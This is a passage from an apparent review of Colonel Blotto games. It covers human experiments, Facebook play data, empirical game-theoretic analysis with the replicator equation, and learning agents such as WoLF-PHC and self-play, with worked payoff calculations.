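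The report should also describe the opponent pool well enough for someone else to rebuild it, including how many copies of each strategy it contains and whether the learner trained against the same opponents. Results against a second pool would show how much the ranking depends on the first.

Readers also need to know whether the player randomises, and over which allocations. A language model that gives one allocation for every round is fully exploitable in most versions of the game, but if it chooses again each round, its answers may form a much safer mixture. The report should therefore list the complete allocations in the order they were played.

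Finally, the report needs a best-response check. Under count scoring, dynamic programming can find the exact best response even in large games, if the strategy's probabilities are known. Under majority scoring with 100 troops on five battlefields, a computer can try all 4.6 million replies to a mixture of a few hundred allocations. With nine battlefields there are far too many replies to try, so the report may have to rely on a search. It should then describe how the search worked and give the number of fresh games used to test the best reply found.

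## How people play

In some experiments on human play, each person submits a single allocation without seeing how anyone else plays, so the results reflect how people think about an unfamiliar game. In others, people play many rounds and see the outcomes, so they can also learn from experience.

### A tournament with 120 troops

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, ran a single-round tournament with 6,533 people. The participants were 4,605 students in game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each person divided 120 troops among six battlefields and played that allocation against everyone else's. The score was the number of battlefields won, and a tied battlefield counted for neither player. The only reward was to be named among the top three.

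Arad and Rubinstein wanted to know how people choose when there are too many allocations to consider one by one. The usual model of how players reason is level-k. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the opponent, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In simpler games, most people seem to be at level 1 or 2.

The obvious level-0 choice here is to send 20 troops to each of the six battlefields. But level 1 has no obvious choice, because any allocation with at least 21 troops on five battlefields wins those five against a level-0 player. There are 93,024 such allocations, including (24,24,24,24,24,0) and (21,21,21,21,21,15). A level-2 player would have to guess which of these to expect.

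### Reasoning about one feature at a time

Arad and Rubinstein propose that players decide on a few features of an allocation separately, then look for an allocation that has all of them. Players may apply something like level-k reasoning to each feature, and can reason through more levels for one feature than for another.

One feature of a strategy is how many battlefields it reinforces, meaning how many get more than 20 troops. If most opponents spread their troops evenly, reinforcing five battlefields wins five. If most opponents reinforce five, a player can send 30 troops to each of four battlefields and win about four. Reinforcing only three is less clearly worthwhile, because it wins about three battlefields against opponents who reinforce four but gives up easy wins against everyone who has reasoned less.

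| Battlefields reinforced | Step of reasoning | Share of students | Students' average score | Students' median time | Share of readers | Readers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 113 s | 11% | 2.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 8% | 3.15 | 182 s | 14% | 2.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 26% | 3.08 | 192 s | 33% | 3.05 |
| 3 | Unclear | 22% | 2.95 | 189 s | 22% | 2.89 |
| 2 | None | 19% | 2.59 | 163 s | 13% | 2.54 |
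| 1 | None | 12% | 1.73 | 149 s | 7% | 1.73 |

Most people start from multiples of ten, so a player who expects opponents to send 30 troops to a battlefield can win it by sending 31. Among students, 62% of the numbers ended in 0, 10% in 1 and 3% in 2. Students who used at least one number ending in 1 or 2 took a median of 214 seconds, compared with 137 for those who used only multiples of ten.

People also tended to put their larger numbers in the middle of the row and their smaller numbers at the ends, although all six battlefields were worth the same. For example, 22% of students left battlefield 6 empty, but only 11% left battlefield 3 empty. Arad and Rubinstein don't assign steps of reasoning to where people put their numbers, because there is no single natural starting point. A player who expects opponents to favour the middle could either put even more there or give up the middle and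 try to win the ends.

The response times fit this account, but slow players might simply be more careful. Arad and Rubinstein could also check the account against a simpler game that the newspaper readers had already played. In that game, two players each ask for between 91 and 100 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 100. Asking for 99, 98 or 97 therefore suggests one, two or three steps of reasoning from the obvious request of 100. About half of the readers made one of these requests, compared with 9% in equilibrium.

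Among readers who reinforced four or five battlefields in Blotto and also used a last digit of 1 or 2, 59% had asked for 97 to 99 in the simpler game. Among those who reinforced fewer than three and used neither digit, 39% had. Choices in the two games are therefore loosely linked, though general carefulness could explain part of the link. Overall, 47% of readers reinforced four or five battlefields, compared with 34% of the students. The simpler game may have prompted readers to think in steps.

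### The winning allocation

The same allocation, (2,31,31,31,23,2), won among both the students and the readers, although a different person entered it each time. It averaged 3.83 battlefields per match against the students and 3.77 against the readers. No possible allocation would have done better against the students.

The newspaper winner explained that he or she had decided to give up two battlefields, but still sent two troops to each, expecting others to leave a few battlefields with no troops or only one. The winner put the weak battlefields at the ends, where other people seemed likely to put theirs. Sending 31 troops to three of the other battlefields would beat anyone who had sent 30 to each of four.

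All of the top 30 allocations in each group had exactly two battlefields with one, two or three troops. The winner of a 1990 tournament with 100 troops and ten battlefields used a similar pattern, alternating between 17 and 3 troops. But the exact numbers depended on the opponent pool. In the 11 classes with at least 60 students, eight of the winning allocations were reorderings of (35,31,31,21,1,1) or (31,31,31,25,1,1).

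The winning allocation did well against this crowd, but an opponent who knew it could play (3,32,32,26,24,3) and win five of the six battlefields. An opponent can beat any allocation here in the same way, using the "win small, lose big" recipe from the five-troop game. The winner's explanation is good evidence of reasoning about other people, but the score alone is not, because someone could have picked the same numbers by luck.

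### What players tell their teammates

Arad and Penczynski (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Reasoning in Competitive Resource Allocation Games*, looked for more direct evidence of how people reason. They put 249 students at two Israeli universities into anonymous teams of two. Each student proposed an allocation and wrote a message to persuade their teammate. Teammates exchanged messages simultaneously, so neither could copy the other's reasoning. Each then made a final choice, and the computer picked one of the two at random for the team. The students played two versions of Blotto, one with 120 troops on six battlefields and one with 210 troops on seven.

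Two research assistants read the messages and recorded which features each player mentioned. In the six-battlefield game, players discussed how many battlefields to reinforce in 86% of the classifiable messages, and which ones in 39%. They discussed the last digits on the strong battlefields in about a fifth, and those on the weak ones in a similar share. At least 78% of players considered some feature, even counting every blank or uninformative message against the theory. Another assistant, who didn't know the theory, sorted the messages without preset categories and found similar considerations in similar proportions.

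The messages give less support to the idea that people reason through several steps about their opponents. One player proposed (0,38,41,41,0,0), arguing that concentrating on three battlefields gave a chance of winning half of the six. The player chose 41 because people usually pick round numbers such as 40. Only the choice of 41 depends on a prediction about others. Many players similarly decided how many battlefields to reinforce by setting themselves a target. A person who reinforces four battlefields may therefore have taken two steps of reasoning, or may just want to win a majority.

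Players who mentioned more features proposed better allocations. In the six-battlefield game, the average score rose from 2.49 for players who mentioned one feature to 3.28 for the ten who mentioned four. Arad and Penczynski caution that strategically sophisticated players may both choose better allocations and write fuller messages.

Any count of reasoning steps also depends on where people start. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, used team messages to compare what level-0 players do with what others expect them to do. The two matched in a beauty contest, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. They didn't match in a variant of the 11–20 game, which resembles the shekel game, and neither fitted the usual assumption about level 0. In Blotto, an even split is a plausible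 starting point and the quickest choice, but that doesn't show most players expect it from their opponents.

### Unequal budgets over many rounds

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) tested the theory with unequal budgets in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*. They recruited 128 students at Purdue University and gave one player in each pair 200 troops and the other 120 to divide among eight battlefields. Everyone played 15 rounds in which the larger force always won a battlefield, and 15 in which a lottery decided the winner, with each player's chance equal to their share of the troops there. After each round, both players saw the complete allocations.

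When the larger force always wins a battlefield, the stronger player should send each battlefield a number of troops drawn uniformly from 0 to 50, according to Roberson's theorem. The weaker player should leave each battlefield empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise draw from the same range. Under the lottery rule, both players should instead spread their troops evenly, with 25 per battlefield for the stronger player and 15 for the weaker.

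| Rule | Player | Predicted share of battlefields won | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger force wins | 200 troops | 70% | 71% |
| Larger force wins | 120 troops | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery | 200 troops | 62.5% | 64% |
| Lottery | 120 troops | 37.5% | 36% |

Allocations also broadly fitted the theory. Under the rule that the larger force wins a battlefield, weaker players often left some battlefields empty, while stronger players usually covered them all. Only 0.5% of allocations to a battlefield were above 50. Under the lottery rule, allocations centred on 25 and 15.

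The average number of battlefields won can match the equilibrium even when only one side plays well, so the match is weaker evidence of good play by both sides than it seems. Against a stronger player who follows the equilibrium, each troop the weaker player sends wins an average of 1/50 of a battlefield, up to 50 troops per battlefield. With 120 troops, the weaker player therefore wins an average of 120/50 = 2.4 of the eight battlefields, or 30%, even when sending 15 troops to every battlefield in every round.

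When the larger force on a battlefield always won it, players chose very low and moderately high numbers of troops more often than in equilibrium. They also sent somewhat more troops to the first four battlefields than to the last four, although the order had no effect on payoffs. Under the lottery rule, many players kept varying their numbers instead of spreading their troops evenly, as they would in equilibrium.

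The clearest departure was that players' choices depended on their own earlier choices. In half the sessions, players met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and in the other half they kept the same opponent throughout. The table covers games in which the larger force won, and shows how often players sent a battlefield exactly as many troops as in the round before.

| Player | Changing opponents | Same opponent |
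|---|---|---|
| 200 troops | 52% | about 18% |
| 120 troops | 36% | 24% |

When opponents changed, players also tended to send more troops to a battlefield they had just won than would be expected from the number they had previously sent there alone. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the "hot box" effect because their experiment called battlefields boxes. The effect disappeared when players kept the same opponent.

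When opponents changed between rounds, players who repeated their choices won no fewer battlefields, because the next opponent usually couldn't connect them to their past choices. The most successful stronger player in these sessions left 77 of 112 battlefield choices unchanged from the previous round. With a fixed opponent, players who varied their numbers more did better, up to a point, and the most successful stronger player repeated only 24 choices. People seem to randomise more when being predictable would hurt their results, but they still don't draw a fresh allocation at random each round.

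An earlier version of the paper, *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), reported support for "all major theoretical predictions". The 2011 version reports support for the main qualitative ones and notes that totals pooled over players and rounds may not describe any individual. In their study of people and language models, Dagaev and colleagues call this experiment's evidence on equilibrium play mixed. That seems fair, since the pooled frequencies resemble an equilibrium but the sequence of choices does not.

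### How weaker players concentrate their troops

A weaker player keeps a chance of winning mainly by leaving some battlefields empty. Suppose the stronger player has 24 troops and sends three to each of eight battlefields, while the weaker player has 16. If the weaker player sends two to each battlefield, it loses all eight, but if it sends four to each of four battlefields, it wins those four.

Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, tested whether people understand this with 144 participants. Each person played eight rounds against the same opponent. After both had divided their troops, the computer drew one battlefield at random from each player's allocation, and the player with the larger number won the round. The two battlefields could be in different positions, so it made no difference where players put their larger numbers.

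Avrahami and Kareev conclude that both weaker and stronger players took their relative strength into account when dividing their troops. Players with equal budgets were further from equilibrium. When both had 24 troops for eight battlefields, the equilibrium number of troops per battlefield was uniformly distributed from 0 to 6, but in the vast majority of cases people sent between two and four. A quarter of participants began by sending three to each battlefield. An opponent who expected three on each could send four troops to each of six battlefields and win three rounds in four.

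One possible explanation is that a weaker player can see that an even split will lose almost everywhere, and so has an obvious reason to concentrate. When budgets are equal, an even split looks safe, and a player sees the risk only by anticipating that the opponent might concentrate.

In *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions*, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (2014) made some battlefields more likely than others to decide the round. Players gave up more battlefields when they were weaker than their opponents, when the chances were unequal, and when the instructions described the contest in a meaningful context. They tended to send more troops to battlefields that were more likely to count. With experience, both the share of battlefields they gave up and how strongly they favoured the likelier ones moved towards the levels that won more often.

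### What counts as equilibrium play

To judge whether people play an equilibrium, researchers need to know which strategies an equilibrium allows. Arad and Rubinstein knew of no equilibrium analysis of their game, in which ties count for neither player. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* later provided one.

One equilibrium strategy is easy to carry out. The player draws a whole number k from 0 to 40, with equal probability, and sends k troops to each of battlefields 1, 3 and 5 and 40 − k to each of battlefields 2, 4 and 6. The total is always 120, and every battlefield receives each number from 0 to 40 equally often. An opponent who sends t troops to a battlefield, up to 40, wins it with probability t/41. Any allocation of 120 troops with at most 40 on each battlefield therefore wins an average of 120/41, or about 2.93, battlefields.

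The even split and the tournament winner do equally well against the equilibrium strategy, but against the students the even split averaged 2.33 battlefields and the winner 3.83. This difference came entirely from how the other students played. The equilibrium strategy guarantees at least 2.93 against any opponent, which is better than the average entry in either group (about 2.7) but far below the winner's score.

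The harder problem is that many allocations belong to some equilibrium. The paper proves this for any allocation that gives no battlefield more than 40 troops, twice the average. About 64 million of the game's 235 million allocations meet this condition.

The proof swaps numbers between allocations without changing how often each battlefield receives each number. It starts from an equilibrium strategy that pairs up the battlefields and divides 40 troops within each pair, independently of the other pairs. This strategy plays (2,38,31,9,23,17) and (9,31,9,31,38,2) equally often. The proof can replace these two with (2,31,31,31,23,2) and (9,38,9,9,38,17). Each battlefield still receives the same two numbers, so the new strategy is also an equilibrium, and it includes the allocation that won the tournament.

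Choosing (2,31,31,31,23,2), or almost any other sensible allocation, is therefore no evidence against equilibrium play. The paper does rule out allocations that use only one or two battlefields, because they win at most two, while a player can guarantee an average of 2.93. It does not settle whether allocations such as (60,30,30,0,0,0) can belong to an equilibrium.

Game theorists often narrow down a large set of equilibria by removing weakly dominated strategies. An allocation is weakly dominated if some other allocation never scores less and sometimes scores more. No allocation in this game is weakly dominated, not even (120,0,0,0,0,0). If A and B are different allocations, A wins at least one battlefield against B, whereas B ties everywhere against itself and scores zero, so B cannot weakly dominate A.

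If a population of players were in equilibrium, every allocation in use would earn the same average score, because anyone with a lower score could gain by switching. The students' average scores ranged from about 1, for sending all 120 troops to one battlefield, to 3.83 for the winner. Arad and Rubinstein therefore conclude that the tournament was far from equilibrium, and this conclusion holds for any equilibrium of the game.

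### Simulating long-run learning

To get a more specific prediction, *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* simulates players who adapt to each other over a very long time. The method is fictitious play:

1. Treat allocations that differ only in order as the same. This leaves 436,140 unordered allocations, and each is worth its average score when both players shuffle their numbers.
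2. After some initial rounds, let each player use the record of past play as a forecast of the opponent's next choice.
3. Have each player choose the allocation that scores highest against that forecast.
4. Add the new choices to the record, and repeat for 50 million rounds.

At the end, 11,008 unordered allocations were in use, about 2.5% of all possible ones. The paper ranks them by how often they appear and compares this ranking with the nine most popular allocations among people. The human list counts different orderings separately, so some unordered allocations have several ranks.

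| Shape of the allocation | Rank among people | Rank in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 troops on every battlefield | 1 | 1 |
| 30 on each of four battlefields | 2, 3 and 7 | 19 |
| All 120 on one battlefield | 4 | Not in use |
| 21 on each of five, 15 on the sixth | 5 | 30 |
| 24 on each of five battlefields | 6 and 9 | 8 |
| 40 on each of three battlefields | 8 | 12 |

According to the paper, eight of the nine popular allocations are among the simulation's top 30, a striking overlap given how many allocations were available. However, the nine allocations are orderings of only six shapes, so the more cautious count is five out of six. The students' order of preference matches the simulation's ranking less well. When all orderings of a shape are counted together, students chose 30 on each of four battlefields more often than 40 on each of three, and 40 on each of three more often than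 24 on each of five. The simulation ranks these three shapes in the opposite order.

Even where the rankings agree, the reasons may differ. People chose the even split quickly, and it was one of their worst choices. In the simulation, it ranked first after millions of rounds of adjustment. By contrast, the allocation that won the tournament was the 47th new best response to appear in the simulation but finished only 272nd. It did well against the simple allocations common early on, then lost its advantage as the simulated opponents adapted.

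The simulation therefore gives a more specific prediction than equilibrium alone, but that prediction depends on one learning rule. The classic proof that fictitious play approaches an equilibrium applies to zero-sum games, and this game isn't zero-sum because of its tie rule.

### Learning is not the same as reasoning

People in the tournament had no earlier rounds to learn from, so their success came from reasoning, habit or luck. In a repeated game, players can also improve by trial and error. They can send more troops to a battlefield they won last time, or drop an allocation that keeps losing, without any theory about the opponent. Better results in later rounds therefore don't show that players have begun to think further ahead.

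Experience does not always lead players to equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is simple. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the equilibrium under the lottery rule was to spread troops evenly. Players' allocations varied less in the last five rounds than in the first five, but the share of choices that exactly matched the equilibrium barely changed, from 45% to 43% for stronger players and from 34% to 37% for weaker ones.

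Experience may also change how people reason, which makes experience and reasoning harder to separate. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate. They asked people for a plan for all the rounds and for their beliefs about other people's plans. They classified a substantial fraction of people as level 1 or level 2, and found that both cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels. In a repeated game, a player may reason about an opponent's whole plan, including how the opponent will react to earlier rounds.

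Researchers could use a similar design for Blotto by withholding all feedback, asking people how they expect others to divide their troops, and checking whether each person's allocation does well against that forecast. This would help distinguish good reasoning from luck, because a player can lose after replying well to a wrong forecast or win after replying poorly to their own.

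## Analysing strategies played on Facebook

Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in *Colonel Blotto On Facebook*, let people choose their own opponents, whereas the organisers decided who played whom in the experiments described so far. They built a Facebook application called Project Waterloo, in which each player divided 100 troops among five battlefields and whoever won more battlefields won the game. One player started a game by submitting an allocation, the other answered without seeing it, and both then saw the result. Players earned a place in a ranking but no money.

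The dataset contains 1,883 games between 632 players. *Behavioral Game Theory on Online Social Networks*, an earlier paper by Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues, reports the same number of games but 685 players.

### Friends, strangers and hidden opponents

A player could challenge a Facebook friend, pick a stranger from a list with names, photographs and rankings, or have the application choose a hidden opponent at random.

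| Opponent | Games | Share won by the player who started the game |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook friend | 524 | 51% |
| Named stranger | 332 | 48% |
| Hidden opponent | 1,027 | 38% |

Kohli and colleagues suggest that people challenged friends whose play they could predict. People may also have challenged friends who were weak players. The hidden games also gave the person answering an information advantage, because they could see who had sent the challenge. Among players who started games of all three kinds, the average score was 53% against friends and 41% against hidden opponents, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The paper at one point describes the difference as evidence that players do better against hidden opponents, but the figures show the reverse.

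The paper also reports that people with few Facebook friends were more likely to win. This is mostly because they played more often. Players with fewer than 100 friends averaged 3.52 points from 6.97 games, and the rest averaged 2.79 points from 5.61 games, so both groups scored about half a point per game. Only the 76 players with at least 500 friends did clearly worse, at 0.44 points per game.

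### What people submitted

The games produced 3,766 allocations, two per game. Counting reorderings as the same allocation leaves 1,402 distinct ones, most of which appeared only once or twice. The most common numbers of troops on a battlefield were 1, 20 and 33. As in Arad and Rubinstein's tournament, people favoured the middle, sending an average of 22.1 troops to the third battlefield and 17.8 to the first.

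About 57% of allocations put more than 20 troops on exactly three battlefields. Kohli and colleagues read this as a possible sign of several steps of reasoning about opponents. But as in Arad and Penczynski's experiment, players may have been aiming only for a majority, which here takes three battlefields. Kohli and colleagues also point out that 97% of the numbers lay between 0 and 40, the range that equilibrium theory predicts under count scoring. The peaks at 1, 20 and 33 don't fit the uniform distribution that the theory also predicts.

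To find the best allocations, Kohli and colleagues calculated the share of submitted allocations that each shape would defeat. The top two were (36,35,24,3,2), with 0.74, and (37,37,21,3,2), with 0.73. These figures, which later work calls win rates, are calculated shares rather than records of games. Only one of the 3,766 submissions was (36,35,24,3,2). Each of the 14 best shapes has 33 to 37 troops on each of two battlefields, 21 to 28 on a third, and one to five on each of the other two.

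### Building a small game from the data

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, used these allocations to study how a population of players might change over time. They built empirical games, small payoff tables whose rows and columns are strategies that people or programs have used:

1. Choose three allocations from the Facebook data.
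2. For each pair, work out the average result when both players shuffle their numbers across the battlefields at random.
3. Put the results into the replicator equation, which describes how the share of players using each allocation changes.
4. Draw the changes as arrows inside a triangle. Each corner stands for a population in which everyone uses the same allocation, and each point inside stands for a mixture.

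They used three allocations at a time because a population with three strategies fits on a flat drawing. Let x_i be the share of the population using strategy i, and let a_ij be the average payoff of strategy i against strategy j. A player using strategy i who meets a random member of the population then earns f_i = Σ a_ij x_j on average, where the sum runs over j. The population as a whole averages F = Σ x_i f_i. The replicator equation is

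dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − F).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes. Its share grows if the strategy earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. A strategy with no users can't appear, because its share stays at zero.

The equation comes from biology, where payoffs stand for reproductive success. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978. They add that some standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are formally connected to it, so researchers also use it to study learning agents. The shares may never settle, but if they settle at a stable point, that point is a Nash equilibrium of the small game.

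### A clear winner among the top three

The first of these small games contains the top three shapes in Kohli and colleagues' ranking: (36,35,24,3,2), (37,37,21,3,2) and (35,35,26,2,2). The table gives the payoff of the first allocation in each match, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss.

| Match | Payoff in the 2018 paper | Payoff if a draw counts as half a win |
|---|---|---|
| (37,37,21,3,2) against (36,35,24,3,2) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
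| (37,37,21,3,2) against (35,35,26,2,2) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| (36,35,24,3,2) against (35,35,26,2,2) | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The two columns differ because of draws. In the first match, the two sets of numbers can line up in 120 ways. The allocation (37,37,21,3,2) wins 72 of them, draws 24 and loses 24, which gives a score of 0.70 if a draw counts as half a win. The published 0.67 fits a rule that counts each draw as a win for both players and then rescales the two totals to add up to 1. Both rules give the same order of strength.

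Since (37,37,21,3,2) beats both of the others, its payoff is above average in any mixture of the three. Its share therefore keeps growing, and every arrow in the triangle eventually leads to the corner where everyone uses it.

Yet this allocation ranked second on Facebook, with 0.73 compared with 0.74 for (36,35,24,3,2). The two results differ because they refer to different opponent pools. The three top shapes account for only 19 of the 3,766 submissions, so the Facebook figures depend almost entirely on how each does against the other submissions. The next table shows the eight most popular shapes and the average score each of the two leaders would earn against them, counting a draw as half a point.

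| Popular shape | Times submitted | Score of (36,35,24,3,2) | Score of (37,37,21,3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (34,33,33,0,0) | 271 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (20,20,20,20,20) | 235 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (33,33,33,1,0) | 127 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (33,33,32,1,1) | 97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (35,35,30,0,0) | 68 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| (100,0,0,0,0) | 67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (35,35,10,10,10) | 58 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| (25,25,25,25,0) | 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

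Against these eight, (37,37,21,3,2) never does worse than (36,35,24,3,2), and it does better when an opponent uses 35s, because its 37s beat a 35 while the other strategy's 35 only ties. These shapes make up about a quarter of all submissions, so (36,35,24,3,2) must gain its lead against the rest, where its advantage is the 24 on its third battlefield. Against (22,22,22,22,12), for example, its 36, 35 and 24 always win three battlefields, while (37,37,21,3,2) wins only when its 21 meets the 12, which happens one time in five.

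Kohli and colleagues' second ranking supports this explanation. When they counted each distinct shape once, however many people had used it, (36,35,24,3,2) stayed at 0.74, but (37,37,21,3,2) fell from 0.73 to 0.70 because its earlier score had depended partly on the popularity of a few shapes.

Tuyls and colleagues conclude that (37,37,21,3,2) is the better choice on average. That is good advice for a player who will face only the three allocations in their table, but (36,35,24,3,2) does slightly better against the Facebook pool. If both players shuffle their allocations across the battlefields, (38,38,22,1,1), which is not in the table, beats (37,37,21,3,2) 60% of the time and loses the other 40%.

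### A cycle among popular allocations

The second game uses three of the eight popular shapes, which Tuyls and colleagues write as (20,20,20,20,20), (1,32,33,1,33) and (10,10,35,35,10). Its payoffs are easy to work out by hand:

- When (20,20,20,20,20) meets (1,32,33,1,33), the numbers 32, 33 and 33 all beat 20, wherever they fall. The even split always loses, so its payoff is 0.
- When (20,20,20,20,20) meets (10,10,35,35,10), each 20 that meets a 10 wins. The even split always wins three battlefields to two, so its payoff is 1.
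- When (1,32,33,1,33) meets (10,10,35,35,10), the two 35s win wherever they fall, and their owner needs one more battlefield. Any 10 that meets a 1 supplies it. The only way to avoid this is for both 1s to meet the 35s. There are ten equally likely pairs of battlefields for the 35s, and only one of them matches the position of the 1s. The payoff of (1,32,33,1,33) is therefore 0.1.

The three allocations therefore form a loop. Kohli and colleagues had already found a nearly identical loop, with (34,33,33,0,0) in place of (1,32,33,1,33).

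At an equilibrium that uses all three allocations, each must earn the same average payoff. The winning margins, measured from the even-match payoff of 0.5, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. In a loop of three, each strategy's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two. The even split therefore gets 0.4/1.4, and the other two get 0.5/1.4 each. Tuyls and colleagues mark this equilibrium on their drawing but do not give the shares, which follow from their table.

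| Allocation | Equilibrium share | Share on Facebook | Payoff against the Facebook mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20,20,20,20,20) | 2/7, or 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| (1,32,33,1,33) | 5/14, or 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| (10,10,35,35,10) | 5/14, or 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The Facebook shares come from the 390 submissions that used one of these three shapes. People chose the even split about twice as often as they would in equilibrium, so the best response to this mixture is (1,32,33,1,33), which wins 74% of the time.

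The replicator equation predicts what would happen next if successful allocations spread. The average payoff is 0.5, so the share of (1,32,33,1,33) at first grows at a rate of 0.25 × (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.06 per unit of time, while the other two each shrink at a rate of 0.03. As (1,32,33,1,33) becomes common, (10,10,35,35,10) meets more opponents it can beat and starts to spread. Its spread then helps the even split, and the cycle begins again.

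For a game like this one, the equation makes the shares follow a closed loop around the equilibrium, so they keep returning to their starting values. Starting from the Facebook mixture, the share of (1,32,33,1,33) would swing between about 10% and 68%. The shares average to their equilibrium values over a full cycle, but at any one moment the population may be far from equilibrium and easy to exploit.

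### How errors in a payoff table affect its equilibrium

Most empirical games don't allow such exact calculations. Researchers usually fill in the table from simulations or records of past games, so each entry is an estimate. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if no entry is wrong by more than ε, an equilibrium of the estimated table is an approximate equilibrium of the true table for the same strategies, meaning that no player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy in the table.

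The proof compares a player's current strategy with an alternative. In the estimated table, switching gains nothing. The alternative may be worth up to ε more than its estimate, and the current strategy up to ε less, so the true gain from switching is at most 2ε. Wellman and colleagues also show that every exact equilibrium of the true table is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one, again within 2ε.

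The remaining question is how many games it takes to make ε small. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over n independent games is wrong by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

Tuyls and colleagues apply this to three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which played each other in pairings of 63, 65 and 133 games. With a probability of at least 0.78, all three estimates are within 0.15 of the true values. The guarantee is loose because a player could still gain up to 0.30 by switching, which could turn an even match into an 80% chance of winning. Reaching an ε of 0.05 with 95% confidence would take more than 950 games per pair.

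A wider range of payoffs greatly increases the number of games needed. In one small poker game, payoffs could range from −13 to 13, and Tuyls and colleagues had 100 games for each entry in a table of trained strategies. They would have needed about 886,000 per entry for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. Wellman and colleagues describe newer methods that need fewer games, either because they take advantage of results that vary little or because they stop sampling combinations of strategies that are unlikely to be part of an equilibrium.

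Blotto avoids this problem. Once two players have chosen and shuffled their shapes, the rules determine the result of every possible line-up, and a computer can average over all of them. There is therefore no sampling error, and ε is zero.

### What three allocations leave out

The bound covers only the strategies in the table. Wellman and colleagues note that adding strategies to a game never reduces the most a player can gain by switching, and may increase it. An exact equilibrium of a small game can therefore be a poor strategy in the full game.

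The equilibrium mixture for the cycle above plays the three allocations in the table with shares of 2/7, 5/14 and 5/14, and none of them can beat it on average. But (37,37,21,3,2), which people submitted 17 times, scores 1, 0.9 and 0.6 against them, so it wins 82% of its games against the mixture. Because it beats all three, even a few players using it in the simulated population would be enough for its share to grow until everyone used it and the cycle disappeared. Whether a researcher finds a cycle or a clear winner can therefore depend on which three of the 46,262 possible shapes they pick.

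The payoffs also assume that players shuffle their allocations across the battlefields. The popularity figures count all orderings of the same five numbers as one allocation, but real players preferred some battlefields to others. Suppose that everyone who used 33, 33, 32, 1 and 1 put the 1s at the two ends, and everyone who used 35, 35, 10, 10 and 10 put the 35s there. The 35s would then win only the two end battlefields, so (1,33,33,32,1) would win every game between the two strategies instead of one in ten. It also beats the even split, so there would be no cycle. Calculating the payoffs from the orderings that people actually submitted would show how much these preferences change the results.

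Finally, the equation predicts movement around the cycle, but the shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 are totals over the whole dataset, so they cannot show whether it happened. Tuyls and colleagues say only what would follow if people adapted by survival of the fittest. The equation assumes that players meet at random and that strategies spread according to their success. On Facebook, many players chose their opponents, and some met the same person repeatedly and could adapt to that person's habits. Kohli and colleagues found that people who had played more games won a larger share of them. This may reflect learning, but people who win may also be more likely to keep playing. A direct test would sort the games by date and check whether (33,33,32,1,1) became more common at the expense of the even split, and whether (35,35,10,10,10) then followed.

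## What trained agents learn

A trained agent adjusts its strategy based on the results of its games, so what it learns depends heavily on its training opponents. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) studies two agents learning against each other in a game small enough to solve by hand. One player has four regiments and the other has three, which they divide between two battlefields. The winner of a battlefield gains one point plus one for each enemy regiment there, and the loser loses the same amount.

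In equilibrium, the larger army sends all four regiments to one randomly chosen battlefield with probability 8/9, and otherwise splits them evenly. The smaller army splits its three regiments two and one with probability 8/9, and otherwise keeps them together. The larger army gains 14/9 points per game on average.

Both agents used a learning rule called WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast, policy hill-climbing". Each agent estimates the average payoff of each allocation and shifts a little probability towards the one with the highest estimate. It takes small steps while its current strategy is doing better than the average of its past strategies, and larger steps otherwise. Both agents' probabilities settled at the equilibrium values. Bowling and Veloso explain that such an agent learns a best response if its opponent's strategy stops changing, so if both agents settle, they must have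 reached an equilibrium.

In a second experiment, the larger army controlled only two of its regiments, and the other two were placed at random. The smaller army's agent had no information about this handicap but learned to exploit it, and its average payoff rose from −14/9 to 0. These results show that a simple rule can learn to randomise correctly when the payoff table has only 20 entries. In larger games, an agent can't try every allocation often enough to learn this way.

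### Self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version, and each improved version becomes the next opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that this works well in games like chess because an agent learns little from an opponent it almost always beats, and self-play keeps supplying stronger ones. But the method assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

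In the game with five troops on three battlefields, self-play might start with (3,2,0). A best response is (0,3,2), which loses to (2,0,3), which loses to (3,2,0). Training can repeat this cycle forever, and an opponent who knows the agent's current allocation can beat it every time. Playing the three allocations with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy, but self-play drops each allocation when it moves to the next instead of mixing them.

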